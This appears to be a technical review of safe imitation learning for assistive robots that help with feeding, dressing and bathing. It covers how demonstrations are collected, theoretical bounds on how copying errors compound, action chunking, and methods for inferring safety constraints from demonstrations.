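# Safe imitation learning for robots that help people with everyday physical tasks

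## What robots learn from demonstrations, and what safety requires of them

Assistive robots help people with everyday physical tasks such as eating, dressing, bathing or fetching a glass from another room. The person whom the robot physically helps is called the care recipient. A typical assistive robot is an arm on a wheelchair, a table or a wheeled base, with a gripper or tool at its end and cameras that watch the care recipient and the room. Engineers used to program such arms movement by movement, but they increasingly use imitation learning, also known as learning from demonstration. A person does the task or steers the robot through it while sensors record what happens. Each recording is called a demonstration. A computer then fits a program, called a policy, to the demonstrations, and the policy turns what the robot senses into its next movement.

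Nobody has usable equations for easing a sleeve over a stiff elbow, but nurses and relatives do it every morning, so having robots copy them is an obvious approach. However, a copied skill is not guaranteed to be safe. Demonstrations mostly show the task going well, with few examples of what would hurt. A policy also cannot copy what the sensors did not record, which in physical care is very often force.

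### Three ways to demonstrate

Researchers usually classify demonstrations by whether a person guides the robot's arm by hand, controls the robot remotely, or does the task while the robot watches. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on robot assembly, uses the same classification.

In hand guiding ("kinesthetic teaching" in the literature), the motors carry the arm's weight so that a person can take hold of it and move it. The robot logs its joint angles, and it can also log force if it has torque sensors in its joints or a force sensor at the wrist (*Automatic Derivation of an Optimal Task Frame*, 2024). Novices find the method easy. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught three tasks on an electronics test board by hand guiding, joystick and hand gestures, giving 168 demonstrations. Wrapping a cable took about 24 seconds by hand guiding and more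 than a minute by either of the other methods. When the robot replayed the recordings, hand guiding also did best on that task (58%) and on touching a probe to a point (83%), while the joystick did better than hand guiding at picking up a peg (99% to 88%). These replay results are weak evidence of how well a trained policy would do. The recordings included the robot's pose, the gripper's state and camera images, but not force. Hand guiding also requires someone who can comfortably move a robot arm, which rules out many of the people the robot is meant to help.

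Even with a force sensor, hand guiding records force badly. If a carer grips the robot's wrist and presses a sponge against someone's back, the wrist sensor registers the carer's push mixed up with the resistance of the skin. Xie and Correll (2025), in *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models*, a survey of robots that learn from touch, describe laboratories that put sensors in the fingers to get round this. The recorded positions mislead too. The sponge sits at the surface of the skin, and a robot that drives to exactly that position arrives without pressing. To press, many robots aim at a point slightly beyond the surface, as though a spring joined the hand to that point:

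$$F = K\,(x_{\text{aim}} - x)$$

where $x$ is where the hand is, $x_{\text{aim}}$ is where the controller is trying to put it, and $K$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. With $K$ at 1,000 newtons per metre, aiming 5 millimetres too deep into something that does not give adds 5 newtons. In *DexForce* (2025), policies trained on hand-guided recordings succeeded 76% of the time across six tasks when the researchers built the contact force into the recorded actions. Without that step they hardly ever succeeded.

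In remote control (teleoperation), a person operates the robot without touching it, using a joystick, a virtual-reality headset, or a "leader" arm whose movements a "follower" arm reproduces. On many systems, the operator can't feel what the robot touches. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that operators had to judge contact by eye, which was often not good enough because the robot's hand and the object blocked their view.

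Leader-follower systems do record some information about force, by accident. When the follower arm meets a surface, it stalls while the operator keeps pushing the leader arm, so the gap between their positions grows with the push. A policy trained to output the leader's positions reproduces this gap and therefore, roughly, the pressure. In *Beyond Implicit Force*, Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026) compared a policy trained on the leader's positions with one trained on the follower's. In 20 attempts each at wiping a board, the first succeeded 60% of the time and the second 15%, and the robot using the second tended to hover above the surface. Adding torque estimates from the motor currents raised the success rates to 90% and 95%, respectively. How hard a robot presses can therefore depend on the recording equipment, and hand guiding has no leader arm to create the gap. Some laboratories instead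 feed the robot's contact forces back to the operator's hand, or have people demonstrate with a hand-held gripper that contains force sensors. Xie and Correll call the hand-held grippers promising, and describe the feedback systems as expensive, hard to scale and often built for a single task. They also found that the amount of force involved in the tasks was reported for only seven of the 25 touch-based systems they reviewed.

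Recording a person at work with video or motion capture is the most natural method for the demonstrator, but the data transfers least directly to the robot. Simple imitation of human video fails, according to *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026), because the robot looks and moves differently from a person. Cameras also do not measure force, though gloves with pressure sensors can record some of it. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians washing six people while wearing gloves with 65 pressure pads each. They treated every force as perpendicular to the pad, so the data omits the drag of a cloth across skin. When a soft robot hand replayed the movements on a mannequin, it frequently lost contact or pressed too hard because the mannequin did not quite match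 the computer's model of it. They then put the same glove on the robot, which moved toward the mannequin until the total pressure matched the recording and backed off when the pressure was too high.

### From recordings to a policy

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It takes the recorded situations and fits the policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \big\rVert^{2}$$

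Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation (camera images, joint angles, perhaps forces), $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action in it, $N$ is the number of these pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's as small as possible.

This formula has no term for harm. A spoon two centimetres too high gets the same penalty as one two centimetres too low, even though the higher spoon is nearer the eye. The average also covers only situations that the demonstrator encountered. Xie and Correll call behaviour cloning "very brittle" outside those situations. Small copying mistakes can lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger mistakes, a problem known as compounding error.

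Current policies differ mostly in how they produce the action. An action-chunking policy predicts a sequence of movements at once; Wong and colleagues used chunks of 100 actions at 50 a second, or two seconds of motion. Training still minimizes the squared error, now over the whole chunk, and adds a penalty that constrains a hidden variable representing the style of the movement. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible movement remains, which suits tasks that people do in several different ways. A vision-language-action model is a much larger policy, built on a network already trained on images and text, that maps camera images and an instruction such as "bring me the cup" to robot movements. In April 2025 Xie and Correll found that the large general-purpose robot models were trained on vision, language and the robot's own motion, but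 not force. Research groups have since built versions with force or torque input, though Wong and colleagues still describe that work as emerging.

The policy need not act alone. In shared control the person and the robot steer at the same time, and a rule (the "arbitration law") combines their commands. The simplest rule is a weighted average,

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

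where a larger $\alpha$ gives the person more say. An average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the person steers left around a cup and the robot steers right, the blend goes into the cup. Shared control also differs from an intervention, in which a person takes over from the policy altogether for a while. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found assistive robots to be the commonest application, with 49. Across all 195, 41 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was 10. That is a thin basis for claims about safety.

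### One spoonful, four kinds of constraint

Suppose a robot carries a spoon from a bowl to a person's mouth in 20 seconds and chooses 10 actions a second. One mouthful then takes 200 actions, each a small movement of the spoon based on the latest camera images, joint angles and force at the handle. A constraint is a condition that the robot must satisfy at all 200 steps, so violating it even once is a failure.

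A common notation writes a constraint as a function $h(x)$ of the situation $x$, with $h(x) \ge 0$ when all is well. The situations in which every constraint holds make up the safe set. (Control barrier functions use $h$ to limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of that set.)

Geometric constraints concern where things are. "Keep the spoon away from the eyes" becomes

$$h(x) = \text{distance}(\text{spoon},\ \text{eyes}) - d_{\min}.$$

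*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to keep a robot with a knife at least 10 centimetres from any person. That rule would have to change for feeding, because the spoon must come closer than that to deliver food. The limit would have to apply to particular parts of the face, which the robot must locate as the head moves.

Force constraints limit how hard the robot presses. The simplest is $h(x) = F_{\max} - F$, but a single ceiling may not be enough. For example, a spoon that knocks a tooth and one that leans on the tongue might reach the same peak force and do quite different damage. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting how quickly force rises and how much accumulates over time, as well as its size, with different limits for different regions.

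Other constraints depend on what the objects are. A robot can safely move a spoonful of yoghurt across the person's lap, but moving a mug of hot tea along the same path is dangerous. Position, speed and force can be identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only those quantities cannot distinguish them. The robot has to recognise the tea, and the system has to translate "no hot drinks over a lap" into a forbidden region that the controller can use.

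Other constraints apply to only one person. *WAFFLE* (2025) studied when a feeding robot should offer the next bite. One participant, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, could barely move his head and neck and needed the robot to put the food inside his mouth. Another, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, preferred it to stop outside hers. A rule that the spoon must never enter the mouth would suit her but leave him unable to eat. Wu and colleagues separate hard constraints, which the robot must never break, from soft ones, such as not blocking the view of the television, which it may relax when necessary. Whether a personal constraint is hard or soft depends on the user, because one person may need what another only prefers.

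### Why physical care is unusual

Robots that help people with physical tasks often have to touch them, whereas much of robot safety consists of avoiding contact. Zhang and colleagues call a task contact-rich when it needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Washing someone's back is a clear example. They argue that position alone is not enough to judge the safety of such tasks, because a command to move into a stiff surface produces a large force.

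The person a robot touches may also be unable to pull away, push its arm aside or call out. A healthy volunteer who leans back from a badly aimed spoon corrects the robot's error without anyone noticing. Someone with paralysis cannot make that correction, so a policy that relied on it in testing will not have it in use.

Recordings that include such people are scarce. Wu and colleagues observe that those who most need robotic help appear least in the datasets, and that researchers collected most robot training data with no human present. Existing care datasets use substitutes. In Lakshmipathy and colleagues' study, clinicians washed six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31. *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 19.8 hours of recordings of 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, performing 15 care tasks on one of two manikins covered in touch sensors. Liang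 and colleagues argue that manikins stand in well for fully passive patients, which seems fair for lifting and rolling but less convincing for pain, spasm or fear, which manikins do not have. For *HHI-Assist*, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025) filmed pairs of people helping each other to sit or stand up. They did not require experience of giving or receiving care, and they warn that the motions may not be safe for clinical use.

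The demonstrators are also unrepresentative. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) write that most tests of whether non-experts can teach robots took place in laboratories with a roboticist at hand. They plan to have carers of older adults teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic test home, but have not yet published results.

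### Three questions, and what could answer them

People need to specify any limit on a robot of this kind, verify that the robot stays within it, and update it as needed. In the spoon example, someone has to decide what "gently" means in newtons and for which user. Someone also needs good reason to believe that all 200 actions will stay within that limit. When the user's neck stiffens or the manufacturer retrains the policy, people may need to revise the limit and check again that the robot stays within it.

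Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A mathematical proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow, even untested ones, but a proof about distance to the eyes is only as reliable as the camera's estimate of where the eyes are. Simulation can run thousands of meals, including dangerous ones, on a modelled face. Experiments on real robots include the effects of real motors, friction and sensor faults, but usually use objects, manikins or healthy volunteers in place of the care recipient. Trials with people who need care can show whether the limits suit their bodies, but are poor at detecting rare injuries. After 300 independent mouthfuls without an injury, the upper 95% confidence bound on the injury rate is still about one in 100 mouthfuls. Reports from homes can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate without a count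 of the meals served.

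## Mathematical results on how copying errors grow

A policy can match its demonstrator almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail when it runs the robot. Suppose developers test the policy on recordings of the spoon task that they held back from training. At each of the 200 steps, they give the policy the demonstrator's situation and compare its movement with the demonstrator's. The policy's output at step 30 doesn't change step 31 of the recording, but on the real robot it moves the spoon. If the spoon goes a few millimetres too far left, step 31 starts somewhere no demonstration passed through. Compounding error begins this way, and the test on recordings doesn't measure it.

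Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to a standard assumption of machine learning, that a model's training data and its later inputs come from the same source. Imitation learning breaks that assumption because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. They also worked out how large the resulting errors can get.

### The quadratic bound

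Give every step a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as a step can be), and write $J$ for the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Let $e$ be the policy's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over all the steps and measured in the demonstrator's situations. Then

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2 e.$$

The reasoning is short. Write $e_t$ for the chance of a mismatch at step $t$, so that the $e_t$ add up to $Te$. Until its first mismatch, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in situations that the demonstrator could have reached. The chance that the first mismatch comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that there is no information about how the policy behaves, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain:

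$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = T^2 e.$$

In the spoon example, if $T = 200$ and $e = 0.001$, the bound is 40, equivalent to 40 of the 200 steps going as badly as possible. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.2.

The average reaches 40 bad steps per mouthful only if all the mismatches fall on the first step, so that one mouthful in five goes wrong immediately and stays wrong. If mismatches are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, about 18% of mouthfuls go wrong at some point and the average is about 19 bad steps, still more than 90 times the figure without compounding. No proof can remove the square in general, because there are known problems where the number of extra bad steps grows as $T^2e$.

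### DAgger and the assumption of recovery

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in a racing game from a human player's laps, on a track that floats in space. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the player's laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover near the edge. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program trained on those demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles.

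Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data where the learner goes:

1. Record demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

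In early rounds, the demonstrator can control a fraction of the steps, which keeps a poor policy from filling the dataset with irrelevant situations. In the racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

The guarantee depends on a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Compare the policy running all $T$ steps with the policy running $T-1$ steps and the demonstrator doing the last. Then hand over the last two steps, the last three, and so on until the demonstrator does everything. Each change alters the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a mismatch at that step, so

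$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + u\,T\,e.$$

Here $e$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the rate DAgger tries to reduce. The full guarantee adds a constant and requires that some available policy can fit all the collected data well. With $e = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the spoon's extra cost is at most 1. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is 200 and the bound is again 40.

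A spoon that has drifted two centimetres sideways is easy to recover, so $u$ is small, but an eye injury from the spoon is not easy to undo. If an injury counts as one bad step, $u$ can stay small, but the injury then has the same weight as a dropped pea. If it counts as ruining the rest of the meal, the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears. The procedure also deliberately runs half-trained policies, which is harmless in a racing game but dangerous with a spoon near someone's face. Later versions let a person take over during these runs.

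### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound starts from a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how good a policy can get from a fixed number of demonstrations, and found much less reason to worry about long tasks. They studied policies that assign a probability to each possible action and train by minimizing the "log loss":

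$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

where $\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of the candidate policies would copy them exactly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{shortfall against the demonstrator} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

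where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $R$ is the range of the total score for a whole task. The number of steps does not appear. If a delivered mouthful scores 1 and anything else scores 0, then $R = 1$. With 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the success rate falls short by at most 8.5 percentage points, whether a mouthful takes 200 steps or 2,000. (A neural network amounts to far more than 1,000 candidates, so nobody should take 8.5 as a forecast.) If every step has its own score, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the bound, but only linearly.

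The proof uses the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a whole attempt, here one mouthful. That chance is the same whichever of them moves the spoon, because they move it identically until they first disagree. Switching from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's therefore adds no penalty. The earlier arithmetic still holds for a policy with $e = 0.001$, but for a given number of demonstrations, the chance of a disagreement during a mouthful does not necessarily rise with the number of steps.

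The guarantee also requires the policy to use the same network at every step, or at least to share parameters between steps, as most current policies do. The assumption of a perfectly consistent demonstrator is harder to accept for care, because carers' choices vary a good deal. With such variation, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and if the task is scored at every step, the quadratic penalty returns in the worst case.

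Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no method that queries the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can do better for every set of policies. They note that real tasks may not meet those conditions, for instance when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator.

### Continuous movements

A robot arm's commands are positions or speeds rather than choices from a list, so a policy that outputs 12.31 millimetres where the demonstrator chose 12.30 has failed to match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets arbitrarily close to the right action but is expected never to match it exactly. The error rate $e$ is then 1, and the quadratic bound for the spoon task is 40,000, even though the task's total cost cannot exceed 200. The guarantee from Foster and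 colleagues also fails, because it too relies on exact matches when the demonstrator always acts the same way.

One might hope that small errors stay small if the robot is stable. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance fades. If it shrinks by a tenth at every step, a 10-millimetre knock is down to 3.5 millimetres after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues assumed stability of this kind twice over, both for the system left alone and for the system under the demonstrator's control. They still found problems in which any "simple" policy has an error, when it runs, of at least

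$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case. Here $\varepsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, the error achievable on the demonstrator's own situations from $n$ demonstrations, $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy's response may change, and $C$ is a constant. Over 200 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 17,000. A policy counts as simple if its average response is smooth, it has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every situation. Ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth network fits that description. The choice of training algorithm makes no difference as long as it learns only from recorded demonstrations.

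### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Along the demonstrated path, the systems respond identically and their demonstrators act identically. The systems differ only in how they respond to a sideways deviation, which the demonstrations do not show.

Let $x_t$ be the sideways deviation at step $t$ and $a$ the strength of the policy's response to it. For one choice of the numbers in the construction, a policy that copies the demonstrator along the path produces

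$$x_{t+1} = (1.5 + a)\,x_t \quad\text{in system A}, \qquad x_{t+1} = (-0.875 + a)\,x_t \quad\text{in system B}.$$

The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. System A requires $a$ between −2.5 and −0.5, and system B requires $a$ between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. The best compromise, −0.3125, makes the deviation grow by 19% a step in either system, or about 31-fold in 20 steps.

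This can happen even though both systems are stable if left alone. In system A, a sideways deviation disturbs the motion along the path, and that disturbance normally pushes the deviation back. Copying the demonstrator's movements along the path cancels this push. The demonstrator makes a sideways correction to replace it, but the learner has never seen that correction. The first small deviation comes from another region of the construction, where the right action follows a curve that no finite number of examples can determine exactly.

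The argument depends on the learner not knowing the equations of motion. If engineers know them, they can restrict the learner to policies that keep the system stable, and errors no longer grow exponentially. Engineers know these equations fairly well for a robot arm moving through free air, but not for one easing a sleeve onto a person.

A separate theorem covers systems that are unstable when left alone but that the demonstrator can control. In these systems, copying errors can grow by a factor of $2^{T}$ over $T$ steps, up to a cap, so an error of one in a million can grow to order one in 20 steps. This result applies to every policy, including those with memory or elaborate randomness. The theorem requires a system with many variables, at least 48 for a task of 200 steps, which is more than the number of joint positions and speeds in a single arm. Cloth and soft tissue could easily have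 that many, but nobody has shown that they behave like the system in the proof.

### Chunks, noise and spread-out data

Policies that are not simple can escape the result for stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several kinds of policy on a system they had constructed. Ordinary behaviour cloning did badly, and its performance when run got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, which is usually a sign that training is going well. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Random movements beat every learned policy, which shows how contrived the test is.

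Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained why chunks can help. During a chunk, the robot carries out planned movements without reacting to new measurements. In a stable system, earlier deviations fade in the meantime, before the policy has another chance to amplify them. They proved that the squared distance from the demonstrator's path then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The conditions are that:

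- the system is stable without feedback from the policy;
- the chunks are long enough, though the required length is usually modest;
- the policy's actions would stabilize some model of the system, even an inaccurate one;
- the robot executes the chunks, and does not just predict them and then replan at every step.

On "tool-hang", a simulated robot-arm task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate. Low-level controllers that track position commands make such arms stable in the required sense. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

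I find this trade-off uncomfortable for physical care. Wong and colleagues used two-second chunks for wiping a board, but when a robot is feeding someone, two seconds would be a long time to ignore them turning their head. A separate controller could monitor for contact during the chunk, but if it interrupts often, the robot is no longer executing the chunks that the theorem requires.

The other remedy is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning is enough if the demonstrated situations are spread smoothly in every direction around the path and both the demonstrator and the policy are smooth. Once the error on the demonstrations is small enough, the robot's error when it runs the policy grows at most linearly with the length of the task, apart from a term for thinly covered regions. A steady-handed carer who always brings the spoon in along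 the same line may give the robot demonstrations that lack this spread.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues create some of that spread deliberately. They randomly disturb the demonstrator's actions as the robot executes them, but record the actions the demonstrator intended. Mixing these recordings with undisturbed ones gives a bound that grows linearly with the length of the task, even for systems that are unstable when left alone, if they are smooth and the demonstrator can stabilize them. In the HalfCheetah simulation, one round of this did about as well as DAgger, but recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy.

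Remote control suits this method because the operator's command and the robot's movement are separate signals, whereas in hand guiding they are mostly the same. The disturbances have to be fairly large to be useful, which means jerking the spoon about while someone demonstrates. A manikin could replace the care recipient, but it would not move like a person. The demonstrators in these experiments were trained policies, so the results don't show how well a person would cope with the jerking.

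### Averages and single harmful steps

All these results bound an expected total, either of cost or of distance from the demonstrator, but the constraints in the spoon example must hold at every step. Even with the figure of 0.2 for errors that do not compound, someone who takes 90 mouthfuls a day would meet 18 mistakes daily, which would be too many if each error mattered. Reducing that to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 6.6 million steps. Most mismatches would be harmless, but the bounds do not distinguish them from harmful ones.

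The average error can also be small when a few runs go badly wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a policy for a system that multiplies any deviation by either 1.1 or −1.1, say, where the learner does not know which. The policy flips a coin at each step to choose which way to correct. Each flip has an even chance of removing the deviation for good or making it 2.2 times as large. If the initial error is a tenth of a millimetre, the average deviation after ten steps is about a quarter of a millimetre. The spoon is exactly on the path in 1,023 runs out of 1,024, and 27 centimetres away in the remaining one. This is a toy example, and I know of no evidence that real diffusion policies behave this way, but the policy does well on the kind of average that the theorems bound.

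The bounds also include the demonstrator's own cost, so a perfect copy of a carer who presses too hard will press too hard. The proofs assume that the policy receives all relevant information about the situation, but many recordings of physical care leave out force.

The theorems prove that exponential growth is possible, using cases built for the purpose, but they do not establish how often it occurs in real tasks. The experimental results are mixed. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot with continuous movements, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. In the HalfCheetah simulation, ordinary behaviour cloning did much worse than methods that showed the policy how to recover. Neither simulation includes a person, and these papers report no measurements of error growth in feeding, dressing or bathing.

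## Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

When a carer moves hot tea around someone's lap instead of over it, the recording shows the detour but not the reason for it. A policy trained on the recording may copy the detour and still carry tea over the lap once the table has moved. Constraint inference aims to recover the rule behind the movement, so that the robot can follow it in tasks nobody demonstrated. The carer could also state the rule, but people rarely think to mention everything they avoid.

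### The path not taken

Suppose the carer has to move the tea from a side table to a tray on the other side of a wheelchair. The straight path is 60 centimetres long and crosses the lap of the person in the chair. The carer takes an 80-centimetre path around the person's knees. If the carer wanted the shortest safe path, the 60-centimetre path must contain at least one forbidden point. The same is true of every other path under 80 centimetres that the carer could have taken, such as a 70-centimetre curve over the edge of the lap.

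The recording doesn't show which point is forbidden. We can divide the straight path into six 10-centimetre cells, numbered from the side table. The tea started in cell 1 and ended in cell 6, so both are allowed. At least one of the other four is forbidden, which leaves 15 possible sets of forbidden cells.

More demonstrations narrow down the possible combinations if they go to new places. If the carer moves the tea from cell 1 to an armrest in cell 2, then cell 2 is allowed and seven combinations remain. If the carer later slides the tea from cell 6 to cell 5, only three remain, in which cell 3, cell 4 or both are forbidden. Repeating either trip adds nothing. To show that cell 3 is forbidden, the carer has to make a detour on a trip where a shorter path crosses cell 3 and otherwise only allowed cells. If the lap fills cells 3 and 4, every path along this line crosses both, so the shorter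 path would have to enter cell 3 from another angle.

The recordings also have to include whatever the rule depends on. If they include only positions and somebody carries yoghurt straight across, the recordings contradict each other, because the yoghurt trip implies that every cell on that path is allowed, while the tea trip implies that at least one of them is forbidden. Recording whether the load is hot removes the contradiction, but an engineer has to think of heat in advance.

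### Sampling cheaper paths

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Besides the demonstrations, the algorithm needs the quantity that the demonstrator was minimizing (path length, in the tea example), the equations of motion, the limits on the commands, and the start and goal of each trip.

The algorithm uses "hit-and-run" sampling to find trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstration and respect all the known limits. It starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set. If the demonstration was optimal, each sample must break the unknown rule.

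The next step is an integer program, a search over variables that must be whole numbers. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The solver looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated path}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled cheaper path. Usually many assignments do. To find out whether a cell is certainly forbidden, one can fix it as allowed and solve again. If no solution remains, the cell is forbidden in every assignment that fits the data. The cells that pass this test are a guaranteed subset of the forbidden region.

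If the assumptions hold, this guarantee means that every cell in the subset is forbidden, but the subset may not include every forbidden cell. A robot that avoids only the subset could still carry tea over part of the lap. A cautious robot would have to stay in cells that are certainly allowed, and on a grid those are only the cells that a demonstration passed through. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per axis, a grid over three-dimensional position has 1,000 cells, and a grid over the joint angles of a seven-joint arm has 10 million.

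In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), Chou, Ozay and Berenson replaced the grid with a shape that has adjustable parameters, such as a box of unknown size and position. The solver can then classify any point as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or uncertain. Assuming a shape makes each demonstration more informative. For example, when cells 3, 4 and 5 were still in doubt, assuming that the forbidden region was a single stretch at least two cells wide would have narrowed it to cells 3–4, 4–5 or 3–5. All of these include cell 4, so it would have been classified as forbidden even though no trip had isolated it. These guarantees hold only if the assumption about the shape is correct.

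The method also allows for demonstrators who are nearly optimal. If a demonstration may cost up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum, only paths that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ count as unsafe. With $\delta = 0.25$, the threshold for the tea is 64 centimetres, and the straight path still counts as unsafe. With $\delta = 0.4$, the threshold is 57 centimetres and the straight path no longer counts, so the detour gives no information about the lap. Someone has to choose $\delta$, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a carer moving a mug.

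### Where the path presses against a limit

Instead of sampling whole alternatives, inverse optimal control examines the demonstrated path itself. If you pull a string tight around a post, it is straight except where it touches the post, and there the post pushes back. A shortest safe path is similar. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained optimum must satisfy under mild technical assumptions, express this mathematically. For a trajectory $\xi$ with cost $C(\xi)$ and a constraint $h(x_t) \ge 0$ at every step $t$, they are

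$$h(x_t) \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\,h(x_t) = 0,$$

$$\nabla C(\xi) - \sum_t \lambda_t \nabla h(x_t) + \sum_t \nu_t^{\top}\,\nabla\big(x_{t+1} - f(x_t,u_t)\big) = 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the constraint affects the path at step $t$. The third condition makes it zero at steps where the path does not reach the limit. The last sum accounts for the equations of motion $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the command and $\nu_t$ are the multipliers for these equations.

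The learner knows the path and the cost function, and looks for an $h$ and multipliers that satisfy the equations. This reverses the usual problem of finding a path given $h$. Where the tea bends around the knees, moving the path inwards would shorten it, so a constraint must be keeping it out. This gives the learner a point on the boundary and the safe direction from there. The learner finds out little about the limits from parts of the path that don't touch one.

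This suggests asking for demonstrations that touch the constraint boundary where it is most uncertain. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) fit a Gaussian process, a model that estimates the constraint and its uncertainty at every point. They draw several plausible constraints from the model and find the most uncertain boundary point of each. They then request a demonstration with a start and goal chosen so that the shortest path should touch that point.

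In simulation, they compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a wheeled vehicle and three differently shaped obstacles, their method classified 99.6% to 100% of 2,500 test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter, their method scored 99.2% and random choice 94.2%. They report that their method also did better on a seven-joint arm, both simulated and real, but give no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

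An optimizer produced these demonstrations using the same cost that the learner assumed, so the tests provide little evidence about learning from human demonstrators. The method's requests for demonstrations could also be awkward for carers. The settings required only a 55% modelled probability that a requested start or goal was safe, and only 30% for some requests. A carer can refuse to put hot tea somewhere that may be unsafe, but the method is designed to request demonstrations in such places.

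### Making the demonstrations likely

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning treats the demonstrator as somewhat random. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.) The usual model makes high-reward trajectories exponentially more likely and rules out any that break the constraint $c$:

$$P(\xi \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_c(\xi)}{Z_c}.$$

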